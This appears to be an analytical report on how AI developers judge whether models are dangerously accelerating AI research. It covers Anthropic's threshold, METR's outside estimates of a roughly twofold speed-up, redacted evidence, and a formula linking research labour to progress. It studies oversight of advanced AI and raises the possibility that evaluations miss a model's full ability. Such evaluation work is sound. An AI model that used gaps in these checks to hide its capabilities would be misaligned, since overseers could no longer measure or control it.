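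Google DeepMind also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new levels as an improvement but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The EU code calls for companies to include a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments, including the possibility that tests did not bring out a model's full ability.

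### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

AI research is a composite capability that developers can observe in use because their own staff work with the models every day, so they can measure end-to-end success as well as the components. Anthropic's policy treats rapid automation of AI research as a danger partly because it could bring on all the other dangerous capabilities very quickly.

The policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also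 be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to produce even more acceleration.

Anthropic adopted this wording after having trouble with an earlier threshold. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In April, it clarified that "doubling" referred to the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not its researchers' productivity.

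A model can meet the threshold in one of the two ways and not the other. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. In its system card dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold.

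The next day, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The two documents are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. The rate of progress depends on many models, thousands of experiments and the people who direct them, so an evaluation of one model can't settle whether that rate has doubled.

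Zinner also traces how the filing changed. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after the fact. A week later, the company added that this had already happened. It explained that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators.

Meeting the threshold does not commit Anthropic to a pause. It plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats, and also to do ambitious security research and systematically check its models' behaviour. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own.

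### METR's estimate of the acceleration

Five days before Anthropic announced its decision, METR published the most detailed outside study of the question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

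The main public measurement uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

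METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If this means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7. That could still satisfy the policy, which requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of a doubling. A stricter threshold that counted only AI's contribution toward the doubling would not be met.

Earlier figures came even closer to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls an early warning threshold. Zinner reports that figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, and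 that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. An estimate with an interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the decision depended on judgement.

These findings show several problems with thresholds based on aggregate outcomes, the first of which is delay. Suppose that an index normally rises by 1 point a month and that individual models typically score 3 points above or below the trend. If the rate doubles, the extra gain takes three months to equal that scatter, and more models must appear before anyone can be confident that the rate has changed. The delay is longer still when measured from the research behind those models, which took place before they appeared.

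The result also depends on which models count. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outside body enforcing the threshold would therefore need access to the company's unreleased models.

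Even when an outside assessor has access, the public may not be able to check its conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and that the public version gives no separate acceleration figures for the stages of training. Readers can therefore learn that the whole process has sped up, but not which part of it limits further acceleration.

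Still, the aggregate measure detected a rough doubling of the company's progress that tests of full automation missed. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, so a threshold that required this skill would have remained unmet.

### Working back from the outcome to the components

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by early November. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument also shows how much a component can improve before the aggregate doubles.

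In an example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, which together increase "effective" scale ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold increase in a year. If computing power still only triples, algorithmic efficiency must improve 27-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that research labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it with the same computing power would then take nine times as much labour. If $L$ is the factor by which AI multiplies research labour, the overall pace in this example is

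$$R = \frac{1 + \sqrt{L}}{2}$$

Doubling research labour raises the overall pace by only about 21%, and quadrupling it by 50%. Doubling the pace takes a ninefold increase in labour. Cotra puts the required increase at four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find as research speeds up, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain.

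On these assumptions, a threshold based on labour could give a much earlier warning. An alarm set at a fourfold increase in labour would go off when overall progress was only 50% faster. But in the formula, extra labour can make up for limited computing power. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, extra labour will help less, and the alarm could go off even if overall progress never doubles.

Labour is also hard to measure. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. The informal figure of twelve has similar weaknesses. Tests such as TasteVal measure how well models choose experiments when everyone has the same coder. This avoids relying on people's impressions, but the tests cover only part of a researcher's work.

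Anthropic's decision to count expected progress reduces the delay in its aggregate threshold, much as a safety buffer does. It also makes component evidence necessary again, because forecasting faster progress requires judgements about labour, computing power and other possible limits on research. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models involved or give the size and timing of the expected acceleration. If Anthropic published those predictions before training the models, outsiders could compare them with the results and judge how much to trust its next forecast.
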